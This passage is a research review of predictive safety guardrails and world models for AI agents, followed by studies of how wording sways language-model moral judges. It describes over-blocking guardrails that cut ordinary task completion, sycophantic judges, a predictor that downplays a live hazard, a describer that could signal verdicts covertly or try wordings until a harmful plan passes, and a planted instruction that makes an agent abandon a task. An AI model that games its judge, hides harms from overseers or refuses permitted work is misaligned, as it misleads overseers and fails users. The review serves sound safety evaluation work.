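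*How To Train Your World Model* measures a predictor's accuracy and usefulness separately because they can diverge. Fidelity is how accurately the predictor forecasts the next observation. Utility is the reward an agent earns when it plans with the predictor, as a share of what it would earn with a perfect predictor.

### Telling outcomes apart

An agent that is choosing between actions needs to know how their results differ. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), from September, trains a predictor for this purpose without giving it any model text to copy. The method, predicted-state matching, has three steps:

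1. The predictor reads the task, the history, the current page and one action, and describes the page that would result.
2. A judge, Qwen3-32B, receives the description and two real pages in random order. One resulted from that action, and the other from a different action on the same starting page.
3. The predictor earns a point if the judge matches the description to the right page, plus a smaller bonus for following the output format.

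The judge doesn't see the task, the history, the starting page or the action, so it can succeed only by using the information in the description.

The method needs records of what several actions would do from the same page. The researchers obtained them by merging recorded runs that had passed through identical pages, which gave 7,730 branching points and 30,920 pairs, some of which they kept for testing. The table shows how often the judge chose the right page when different models wrote the descriptions, compared with 50% for guessing.

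| Describer | Form of description | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained by matching | Free text | 80.8% |
| Dreamer-7B, from WebDreamer | Short summary | 74.5% |
| WebWorld-8B | Page outline | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | Free text | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the same data to write the page outline | Page outline | 47.8% |

The models in the first and last rows share a starting model and training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. Page outlines may still be useful, since WebWorld-8B also writes them and did much better after training on over a million runs. Matching seems to make better use of a small amount of data. It also produced shorter text, averaging 92 tokens against 413 for WebWorld-8B.

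Part of the gain may be specific to the judge used in training, since the lead over Dreamer-7B was 6.3 percentage points with that judge, 4.4 with GPT-4o and 3.2 with Llama 3.1 70B.

The descriptions were still useful for other tasks. In one test, a trained ranking model had to place the preferred action above four rejected ones. It succeeded in 55.8% of cases without predictions, 67.6% with WebWorld-8B's outlines and 72.7% with the new descriptions. In a test on whole web tasks, GPT-4o proposed five actions at each step and chose one. It completed 21.8% of tasks without predictions and 28.5% with a description of each action's predicted result. That test included no other form of description, so it is stronger evidence that predictions help than that this reward does.

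A failed match can come from either prediction error or description loss. In one example, the action opened a menu of forums. Dreamer-7B wrongly predicted that the user's post would be submitted. WebWorld-8B produced a long outline that mostly repeated the existing page. The model trained by matching wrote that the menu was now open.

For a safety judge, the main weakness is that a description can earn the full reward by reporting any difference that distinguishes the two outcomes. Suppose two hospital plans both drop 50 needy patients, but one cuts the average wait to 18 weeks and the other to 22. "The average wait falls to 18 weeks" identifies the first plan and earns the full reward. Mentioning the dropped patients would earn nothing, because both plans drop them. Even if only one plan dropped patients, the wait would be enough to tell the plans apart.

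Some of the trained model's descriptions are vague in this way. After a click on the catalogue button on a shop's admin site, the model predicted "product-related information or settings", such as product listings or inventory options. A judge could recognize the catalogue page from that description, but not whether a price had changed. The prompt also includes an instruction not to hedge, which suits a click on a menu but would keep the predictor from reporting a small chance of serious harm.

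Developers could focus the method on safety by choosing suitable pairs. If two plans had the same waits and costs and differed only in whether needy patients lost their places, the predictor could earn the reward only by reporting that those patients lost their places. *CapRL* (2025) gives developers similar control over image captioning models. It rewards a caption based on how well a text-only model can use it to answer multiple-choice questions about the image, so whoever writes the questions determines what information the caption must include.

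### Rewarding correct verdicts

In *JANUS* (July 2026), Xiong, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a predictive guardrail, rewarding its descriptions partly for the verdicts they lead to. The same model does both the describing and the judging. It first reads the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and summarizes what the agent will probably do next. It then judges the run from the request, the steps and the summary, labeling it safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the "unsafe" label blocks the agent.

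The training data came from simulated runs, cut at 75,180 decision points. At each point, GPT-5.5 supplied the correct label and a summary of how the run really continued. The describer's reward is

reward = (1 − λ) × fidelity + λ × usefulness

Fidelity measures the description's agreement with the true summary, using a model that checks whether each text implies the other. Usefulness is the average score of eight verdicts the judge gives after reading the description. Each verdict scores 0.9 for a correct label and 0.1 for correct formatting. Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

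Suppose one summary of a hospital plan has a fidelity of 0.8 but omits the removals, and the judge is right four times out of eight. The summary's usefulness is 0.55, so its reward is 0.675. Another summary gets some scheduling details wrong, for a fidelity of 0.6, but mentions the removals, and the judge is right every time. This summary's reward is 0.8. The second summary therefore earns the higher mixed reward, although the first would earn more if only fidelity were rewarded. Usefulness depends on correct verdicts rather than approvals, so this describer has no incentive to hide harm, unlike the senders in persuasion theory.

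Xiong and colleagues tested several versions of the guardrail. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful attempts that succeeded, averaged over three safety benchmarks, so lower is better. The last column shows the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Version | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0.432 | 0.680 |
| Mixed reward | 0.072 | 0.680 |
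| Fidelity only | 0.145 | 0.351 |
| Usefulness only | 0.129 | 0.392 |
| Describing and judging trained separately | 0.254 | 0.639 |
| Mixed reward, judge reads the true future summary | 0.052 | 0.680 |
| Mixed reward, judge reads no summary | 0.123 | 0.557 |

Training on fidelity alone or usefulness alone made the guardrail stop fewer attacks and more ordinary work than training on the mixed reward did, so it was worse at telling the two apart. If it had only become stricter, it would have stopped more of both.

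Fidelity alone unsurprisingly falls short, because a faithful summary can fill its few sentences with events that don't affect the verdict. The failure of usefulness alone is more surprising, but it may occur because the summary no longer has to describe the future. The same model writes and reads the summary, so the describer could learn to use some harmless-looking phrase whenever it predicts that the answer will be "unsafe". The judge would then repeat the describer's verdict instead of assessing an outcome. The prompt forbids open verdicts and words such as "harmful", and specifies the neutral style of an audit log, but it can't rule out a hidden signal, and Xiong and colleagues don't test for one.

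Separate training preserved most of the ordinary work but let through far more attacks. Most of that increase came from LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks with delayed harms, where attack success was 0.484, compared with an average of 0.140 on the other two benchmarks.

Xiong and colleagues also varied λ. At 0.25, attack success was 0.078 and the agent completed 0.567 of ordinary tasks. At 0.75, attack success fell to 0.034, lower than with the true future summary, but the agent completed only 0.464 of ordinary tasks. The guardrail is unlikely to have had better information about the future than the true summary provides, so it had probably just become stricter. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance, and repeated runs would make even the large ones more convincing.

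The true summary removes prediction error, but it lowered attack success by only 0.020. The remaining 0.052 must come from the judge or from details that the true summary leaves out. The judge was also given the request and the agent's earlier steps. Without any summary, attack success was 0.123, which still preserves about six-sevenths of the improvement over having no guardrail. The remaining seventh may overstate the summary's contribution, since the judge always had a summary in training and may have performed badly without one.

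It makes sense for a working guardrail to give the judge the history. Xiong and colleagues tell the judge that the summary may be "incomplete, vague, or wrong" and that it should check the summary against the earlier steps. WebDreamer's prompt included only a warning that predictions could be wrong. But in an experiment on descriptions, the history makes it harder to tell what the summary contributed. Predicted-state matching avoids this problem by withholding everything except the description.

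A reward for correct verdicts also requires knowing the correct verdicts in advance. GPT-5.5 supplied the labels and wrote the true summaries, with instructions to describe how any risk unfolds. If it overlooked some kind of harm, neither half of the reward would teach the describer to report it, so the guardrail could learn to describe familiar harms well and still omit a new one.

### Forecasts in a few sentences

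Two other guardrails from 2026 describe futures in text, but neither rewards a description for the verdict it produces. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate computers. In its motivating example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running. The project works, but other services that relied on the old version break later. A description of the next screen would be accurate and reassuring, but it would leave out these later failures.

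SafePred uses a language model to make two forecasts. The short-term forecast lists changes to the screen, such as new windows, deleted items and altered text. The long-term forecast covers whether the action helps or hinders the task, creates obstacles, or does something irreversible. It doesn't predict a series of future screens, because errors build up from one predicted screen to the next.

In one sample, a user asked an agent to indent some lines of code. The file contained a planted instruction to stop work, and the agent decided to give up. SafePred's short-term forecast was "No observable changes", while its long-term forecast was that the action "completely hinders and terminates the task". Judging the action required the long-term forecast, which is already close to a verdict. The same model writes the forecasts, names the safety rules that the action breaks and gives a risk score,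 all in one reply. Since no separate judge reads the forecasts, a harm missing from them may well be missing from the risk score too.

On 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, SafePred raised the share of runs that followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%, and task success from 22% to 35%. Chen and colleagues also report that removing the long-term forecast cut success on tasks with delayed risks from 35.0% to 22.7%, but the 35.0% appears to be for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that the full system completed 11 of the 44 delayed-risk tasks, compared with 10 without the long-term forecast, and followed the rules on all 44, compared with 41. Differences of one and three tasks are too small to show that the long-term forecast helped.

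Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, make the case for short text forecasts on phones. They divide the prediction of a screen into two steps. The first works out what the action changes, such as turning on a setting. The second draws the resulting screen. With o as the current screen, a as the action, z as the functional change and o′ as the next screen,

p(o′ | o, a) = Σ p(o′ | z, o) × p(z | o, a)

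where the sum runs over the possible changes z. Yu and colleagues argue that the drawing step is expensive and "largely unnecessary for safety assessment", because safety usually depends on what an action does, not on how the screen looks. Their model puts the functional change into a sentence and then labels the action safe or unsafe. For example, it learns from a case where a click "enables the 'Install external source applications' option", which is unsafe because it could let in malicious apps.

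The argument is persuasive about colours and fonts, but a one-sentence forecast can also leave out functional details. For example, "The screen transitions to the payment page" doesn't mention a wrong delivery address or a pre-ticked subscription. Appearance can matter too, as when a fake login page imitates a bank's. SeerGuard reduces the risk of missing such details by giving its model the current screenshot, but the screenshot can't show details that first appear on the next screen. Yu and colleagues didn't compare text forecasts with predicted images, so their results don't test the argument directly.

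SeerGuard's model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Better predictions didn't always lead to better risk detection. MobileWorld, another model trained from the same base to predict phone screens, answered slightly more of these questions correctly than the base model (71.4% against 70.2%) but had a lower F1 score for detecting risky runs (0.594 against 0.667). SeerGuard's model, which also had safety training, scored 0.723.

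SeerGuard made agents safer, but they also completed fewer low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues' combined scores imply that, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, refusals of high-risk tasks rose from 49% to 69%, while completion of low-risk tasks fell from 92% to 65%. A guardrail that blocked more of everything would produce the same pattern, so it is hard to know how much of the safety gain came from the forecasts.

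### Whether forecasts inform decisions

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested agents on simulated household chores and on digital work with rules about tools, files and private information. Some agents had no predictor, some could consult one when they chose, and some had a gate that blocked any action the predictor rated too risky.

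Optional forecasts made little difference to safety. On digital work, agents consulted the predictor in 25–47% of runs and changed their planned action after about nine in ten consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. With the gate, safety scores on digital work rose for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion stayed almost the same for one agent and fell for the others, by up to 8.4 points, and the gate used about six times as many tokens as running without a predictor. Results on household chores were mixed.

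Zhao and colleagues then measured how far ahead predictors could detect risks. They gave seven models the start of a recorded run and asked whether a particular action would break a safety rule. The action was either the current one or a later one, up to five steps ahead for digital work and two for chores. The most important measure was recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flagged, because accuracy can stay high even when a predictor misses rare risks.

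For several models, recall dropped sharply after the current action, while accuracy stayed fairly steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well when the researchers asked it directly about a later step, and some models' recall on household chores recovered at the longest horizon. Predicting each intermediate step did not reliably improve recall. With the full safety rules in both cases, Qwen3.5-27B's step-by-step predictions at the longest horizon on digital work had higher accuracy but lower recall than its direct forecasts.

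These misses are mostly prediction errors. Some may be unavoidable, since the predictor has to predict both what the agent will do several steps later and what will follow from it. The misses also make it harder to interpret a forecast that mentions no later harm, since the predictor may have missed it.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the forecasts that passed through the gate. The table shows results on digital work with Qwen3.5-27B as both agent and predictor. The safety score measures how well the agent followed the rules.

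| Forecast | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgment and explanation inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result of trying the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The irrelevant text was readable but useless, along the lines of "This workspace contains several folders and documents." It raised the safety score by 3.46 points and cut completion by 10.49 compared with normal forecasts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't depend on the agent using the forecast's content properly.

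The researchers replaced the predictor's explanation after it had judged the risk, and they kept that judgment, so the gate could still use it to block risky actions. The agent lost the reasons and any advice about a safer alternative, which may be why it finished fewer tasks. The experiment tests whether the agent used the explanation, not whether the predicted outcome informed the risk judgment. The effect varied by model. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, irrelevant text lowered both safety and completion, so the explanation did seem to help there.

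Inversion also changed the judgment. The gate now blocked actions predicted to be safe and admitted those predicted to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1 because the agent could do very little and so broke few rules. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the inverted gate scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

Supplying the action's real result (last row of the table) removes prediction error for one step. This raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini 3.7 Flash but didn't improve it for Qwen3.5-27B or GLM-5.3-Flash. Even a correct account of the next step leaves out later consequences, and an agent can still make an unsafe choice afterwards.

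In one recorded run, the predictor's forecast mentioned the decisive hazard but didn't prevent the harm. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip, which the simulation didn't allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor noted the live strip but wrote that "the hazard is manageable via pouring technique and mug placement". It gave a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. The predictor had reported the hazard but misjudged it, and its wording made the danger sound minor.

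### What a safety score can hide

A high safety score can come from an informed judge or from one that rejects almost everything. Suppose 1,000 hospital plans include 40 with hidden removals. One judge ignores the descriptions and rejects 90% of plans at random. Another uses the descriptions and rejects 90% of the harmful plans and 10% of the clean ones.

| | Harmful plans approved | Clean plans approved | Average value per plan |
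|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 90% at random | 4 | 96 | 0.016 |
| Uses the descriptions | 4 | 864 | 0.784 |

The two judges tie if the safety score counts only harmful approvals. They differ in how many clean plans they approve, which is why the completion scores for SeerGuard and the inverted gate are important.

Good scores on both measures would show that the judge can tell harmful plans from clean ones, but not that the description helped. The judge might have relied on the history, as the JANUS judge largely could. A more direct test would replace the description before the judge reaches its verdict and keep everything else the same. The replacement should be a fluent description of another case, so that the judge isn't merely reacting to missing or strange text. If the judge still flags harmful runs more often than clean ones by nearly the same margin as before, the description contributed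 little.

Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report this test. Removing the summary from JANUS comes closest, but it also gives the judge an input unlike its training inputs. For SafePred and SeerGuard, where one model writes the forecast and the verdict in a single reply, a tester could edit the forecast and have the model write the rest again. If the edited forecast were that a click would only open a help page, and the model still called the click an unauthorized payment, it would be relying on the screen or the request instead of the forecast.

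## Experiments on moral verdicts under different descriptions

A judge that relies on the description may still overlook the fact that matters morally, or give a different verdict when the same facts are worded differently. Researchers have tested for both weaknesses with short stories about moral conflicts, written by people or by language models. None of the stories comes from a consequence predictor, so the results apply to descriptions of predicted outcomes only by analogy.

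### Stories with the moral features already picked out

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that the usual test stories do much of the moral work for the model. Anyone can describe a real situation in countless ways, and the author of a test story has already chosen a way that makes the moral issue plain. They identify five editorial steps:

1. The author keeps only details whose moral importance is obvious.
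2. The author uses words such as "steal", "lie" or "save", which already carry a judgment.
3. The story takes the form of a dilemma and usually ends with a question that has fixed answers.
4. The author leaves out details that are eye-catching but morally irrelevant, such as the weather or a brand name.
5. Readers expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant, so they assume that every remaining detail matters.

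Nobody has already picked out the morally relevant facts in a predicted hospital record. It might contain the line "412 records: list status changed to closed" among thousands of other changes, and someone has to notice that some of those records belong to people who still need an operation. The judge has to notice this if it reads the whole record, but the describer has to if the judge reads a summary, and a judge with excellent moral perception can't make up for a describer that lacks it. Whoever completes a moral checklist would need the same skill to state in its last line that nothing else matters.

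Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, six models read 12 stories from published collections. For each story, each model listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached an overall judgment and identified what other information would help. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

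The second experiment used 12 stories from an unpublished collection, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The stories avoided morally loaded words and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details. The table uses the statistical estimates to show how often people would choose each model's answer over the human answer as the one that better identified the relevant features. A dash means no significant difference from people.

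| Model | Ready-made stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |

On the ready-made stories, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new ones, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighting them. But all six explained their reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did. The weakness therefore seems to be in noticing what matters. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public.

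The gaps are modest, since even Claude would win two comparisons in five. The experiments also differ in several ways, so irrelevant detail, neutral wording or unfamiliar stories could each have caused the drop. Most of the people comparing answers were North American in the first experiment and British in the second. They had no answer key, so a model's writing style may have affected their choices.

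### Moral sensitivity in newer models

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (July 2026) presented a test of moral sensitivity, which they define as the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. The test needs neither human assessors nor a model as judge. They ask a model to list those features for a story, then ask again after adding material that makes no moral difference. If the model is identifying the morally relevant features, the two lists should have the same content.

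GPT-5.4 wrote the 1,000 stories in the MORPH-1K benchmark. The researchers put a short emotional narrative before the story, added irrelevant details to it, or placed it after an unrelated chat. To compare two lists of features, they used a separate model that represents the meaning of each feature as a long series of numbers. They scored each feature by its similarity to the closest feature on the other list, then averaged the scores.

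Feature lists for unrelated stories had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the same story with and without irrelevant material had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86 for eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A much smaller and older model fell to about the level of unrelated stories in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. The irrelevant material changed how many features the models listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and type of material. The researchers think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided up the same content.

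Newer models may well be better at this, but the study can't establish it. The researchers point out that a model can be stable without being accurate, since one that listed "harm, fairness and consent" for every story would look perfectly stable. They also didn't test people or any of the models from the 2025 experiments.

The stories were also easier because their vocabulary made the moral content clear, even with irrelevant material around it. To enter the benchmark, a story had to score at least as high for moral vocabulary as for other vocabulary, and the researchers favoured the clearest examples. The new stories in the 2025 study avoided loaded words, so a hospital record would be closer to those.

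Averaging can also hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features for a clean story but loses one when the story is noisy, such as the patients who no longer have a place on the list. If the other nine have close counterparts with a similarity of 0.86, and the lost one has only an unrelated counterpart with a similarity of 0.61, the average is still 0.835.

### Missing facts and changed words

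Other researchers edit a story and measure how often the verdict changes, which they call the flip rate. The meaning of a flip depends on the edit. Suppose a judge rejects a plan with this description: "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18. The hospital removes 100 patients who still need an operation."

| Edit | Should the verdict stay the same? | Source of the error if the judge now approves |
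|---|---|---|
| Delete the second sentence | Not necessarily | Description (omission) |
| Shorten the second sentence to "The hospital updates 100 entries" | Not necessarily | Description (abstraction) |
| Add that the hospital has two car parks | Yes | Judge |
| Change "removes" to "takes off the list" | Yes | Judge |

After the first edit, approving this plan is wrong, but it can still be the right decision given the poor input, as in the earlier example where 4% of plans hid removals. Either of the last two edits leaves the judge with all the facts it had before, so a changed verdict is the judge's error.

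Unlike omission, pure framing therefore affects only a judge that reacts to wording. Developers can reduce the errors it causes by improving either the judge or the describer.

A judge that rejects everything would have a flip rate of zero, so a good judge's verdict should also change when a decisive fact changes.

### Small edits and changes of viewpoint

In the largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each post in 11 ways, with instructions to keep the central conflict. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict.

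| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | Set a conversation at breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | Cut the narrator's age, height and weight | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant detail | Mention unusually warm weather | 8.1% |
| Add a persuasive remark (six kinds) | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 9.1–12.1% |
| Rewrite in the first person without the forum's jargon | End with "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
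| Rewrite in the third person | Replace "I" with "the main person" | 27.3% |

Some verdicts would have changed without any edit. When each judge read the same unedited post three times, its three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of posts on average, from 3.9% with GPT-4.1 to 13.4% with DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the first three edits had little effect beyond this noise. But these small edits may have had a modest effect of their own, because they counted a flip when one new verdict differed from the majority of three, which should happen less often by chance than any disagreement among three verdicts. The effect of viewpoint is much too large to be noise.

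The result for removed sentences does not show that omissions are harmless. Gemini removed at most a tenth of the text and was told to preserve the conflict, so it should rarely have removed a decisive fact. It may have done so in a post about body image, where it cut the narrator's height and weight and at least three of the four judges changed their verdicts. Those figures could bear on who was at fault, so the judges may have been right to change.

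The persuasive remarks also vary in how much evidence they contain. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence about the narrator that a reasonable judge might take into account, but "I don't think I did anything wrong here" is hardly evidence. Gemini put the second remark in a post by a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which had repeatedly brought on severe anxiety. The remark replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four judges switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all posts, such self-justification slightly increased blame for the narrator. Slanted wording can therefore backfire, although self-praise raised the ratings of Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions.

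The viewpoint edits come closest to testing wording alone. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and found that every one preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are. They also say the judge's instructions were tailored to each format, so the instructions may have caused some of the changes in verdict. Errors by the judges probably account for much of the 21–27%, but not necessarily all of it.

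A judge's verdict flipped more often when its verdicts on the unedited post had already varied. Developers could therefore run the judge several times on the same description and send split decisions to a person. This method would miss cases where one wording consistently sways the judge.

Even a small flip rate could matter when something searches for approval. Suppose that each new wording of a harmful plan has an independent 8% chance of approval. A describer that can try ten wordings will get the plan approved with probability

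1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

In practice, the chances that different edits flip a verdict aren't independent, since flips concentrate in borderline cases and a judge might reject a plainly harmful plan in any wording. But a flip rate measured on single random edits will understate the danger from a describer that chooses words for their effect on the judge.

### Judges that side with the narrator

Viewpoint can also determine which facts the text contains. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT* as part of a benchmark for social sycophancy, a model's tendency to protect the user's self-image too much. They took 1,591 posts where readers of the same Reddit forum had sided with the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other party's side. Each judge read the two versions separately and chose one of two labels to say whether the narrator was in the wrong.

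On average, 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 65% for DeepSeek V3. In related work, Cheng (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including in some cases where the user mentioned manipulating someone.

Cheng and colleagues treat clearing both sides as evidence that the model has no consistent moral position. That is plausible for many pairs, but the two versions differ in their facts as well as their wording. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother left "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the mother's version, she goes out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Her version adds that she needed the night out, changes who she was with, and presents a different act for judgment. A judge could consistently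 hold that the mother may go out and that the teenager may be annoyed. The forum has a separate label for conflicts where nobody is in the wrong, but the test doesn't include it.

The 48% therefore reflects both the judge's bias towards the narrator and whatever GPT-4o added, dropped or reworded. Politeness to the speaker does not seem to be the whole explanation, because rewriting the posts in the third person lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 40% to 35% and slightly raised Llama-70B's, from 67% to 68%. The rewritten posts may still have favoured the original narrator, since replacing "I" does not necessarily remove a slant.

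A describer could create the same problem without speaking for anyone. It might describe the hospital plan from the manager's side, with the budget, the target and the staff shortage, or from the side of a patient who never saw the online message. Both accounts could be accurate and written in the third person, and a judge might still accept the first and reject the second. Developers could test whether the judge or the selection of facts caused the difference by including the facts from both accounts in each version and changing only whose story comes first.

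Newer models still clear both sides in many cases. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of these pairs to four models through both the developer interface and the ordinary chat website.

| Model | Both sides cleared, developer interface | Both sides cleared, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
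| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The stories are identical in both columns, so the differences don't come from the descriptions. Chat websites often add their own instructions and safety measures, but Klem and Peters could not determine which feature caused the differences. A published score for the same model may not apply, so a developer should test the judge with the exact prompt and settings it will run with.

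Deliberation may reduce this tendency. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited the benchmark and extended it to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 showed less of the tendency. However, reasoning models were still sensitive to the format of the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them, including DeepSeek R1, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed when only the instructions changed.

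### The wording of the question, in models and people

The wording of the question, like that of the description, can change the judge's verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and ran a second study with 490 people. They found two biases in the models.

One was a stronger omission bias than people had, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. A guardrail judge with this bias could reject plans unnecessarily if it treats blocking a plan as doing nothing. Its verdict could also depend on whether the describer presents a harm as an act or an omission. For example, "the hospital removes 100 patients" describes an act and "the hospital does not renew 100 patients' places" describes an omission, though the result for the patients may be the same.

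The other was a tendency to answer "no", which, according to the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, every model except GPT-4o had and people did not. Asked "Should the hospital carry out this plan?", a judge with this bias might answer no and block the plan. Asked "Should the hospital cancel this plan?", it might also answer no and let the plan go ahead. The facts are the same in both cases, so the inconsistency is a fault of the judge.

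Haonan Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that such results don't mean the model's moral judgment has shifted. Huang summarizes the effect with a simple formula:

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

P can be read as the probability of a particular verdict and θ as the model's leaning on the case. The question's framing shifts this leaning up or down by m, and s sets how sharply the leaning turns into a verdict. The function σ converts any number into a probability. With m and s both equal to 1, a leaning of 0.5 gives a probability of 82% in one frame and 38% in the other, so the more likely verdict changes. A leaning of 3 gives 98% and 88%, so the more likely verdict stays the same.

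Huang recommends asking the question in several frames. If two frames push the answer equally in opposite directions, averaging θ + m and θ − m gives θ, so a developer could recover the model's leaning by asking both questions. Averaging corrects for the question's wording but not for what the description leaves out.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the answer labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

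Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the task format had a larger effect than most of their edits. On 100 unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. When they gave the models only the post, with no instruction to judge it, 55% of verdicts changed, based on a classifier's reading of the replies. Across a larger set that included edited posts, models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases with the usual instructions but in only 9.2% without any. A developer can keep the format fixed so that it doesn't change verdicts between plans, but the fixed format may still favour approval or rejection.

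The way a dilemma is presented also affects people's judgments. *A moral Turing test* describes the best-known example, in which people are less willing to sacrifice one person by pushing them onto a track than by diverting a trolley, as in the standard dilemma. Two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same general pattern, accepting such trade-offs more readily when the harm was impersonal. But pushing someone is arguably a different act from diverting a trolley, so a changed verdict may be a response to a morally relevant fact.

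PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, which covers the study by Cheung and colleagues, reports that omission bias is common in people but stronger in the models, and that people did not share the models' bias towards "no". Models therefore seem less reliable than people when the question's wording changes. We can't make the same comparison for changes in the story's viewpoint, because neither van Nuenen and Sachdeva nor Cheng and colleagues had people judge the rewritten stories. People might also change many of their verdicts, particularly on the retold conflicts, where the facts change along with the narrator.

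### Testing a judge on predicted outcomes

Developers could adapt these methods to a predictor's output, with matched plans for which they already know the right verdict. One plan might remove 100 patients who still need an operation, and its twin 100 patients who no longer do. The describer would report each in plain wording, in softened wording that keeps the facts, and in a version that mentions only the average wait. Suppose the judge rejects the following shares:

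| Description | Harmful plan rejected | Clean plan rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: "removes 100 patients who still need [or no longer need] an operation" | 95% | 5% |
| Softened: "streamlines the list by 100 patients who still need [or no longer need] an operation" | 60% | 3% |
| Only the average wait | 10% | 10% |

The drop from 95% to 60% comes from the judge's error, because both descriptions include who loses their place. The drop to 10% comes from omitting the removals. A better judge or a rule requiring plain wording might reduce the first drop, but fixing the second requires the describer to report the removals.

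It is hard to be sure that the softened version keeps the facts. To check, developers could ask people who see only one version how many patients in need lose their place. If readers of both versions answer correctly, any difference in verdicts comes from the wording. If readers of the softened version can't answer, that version is an abstraction, and a changed verdict may be reasonable.

Developers would also have to give the describer the full predicted record. If they first summarized the important changes for it, they would be doing the editing that makes ready-made stories easy, and the test would not detect a describer that overlooks the removals.

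## Experiments in which the judge can ask or hear objections

So far, the judge has had one description and no way to get more information. Thinking longer can't recover a fact the description left out, but someone who can see the predicted state may be able to supply it. Suppose again that the judge reads only "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18." Developers could add to this description in four ways.

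| Addition | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Questions from the judge | The judge asks how the wait falls, and the predictor answers that 100 names leave the list without treatment |
| A critic | A second model reads the predicted record and objects that the description leaves out the removals |
| A debate | One model argues for the plan and shows the operating schedule, while another argues against it and shows the closed records |
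| A direct query about harm | Developers ask the predictor how likely it is that a patient who needs an operation loses their place |

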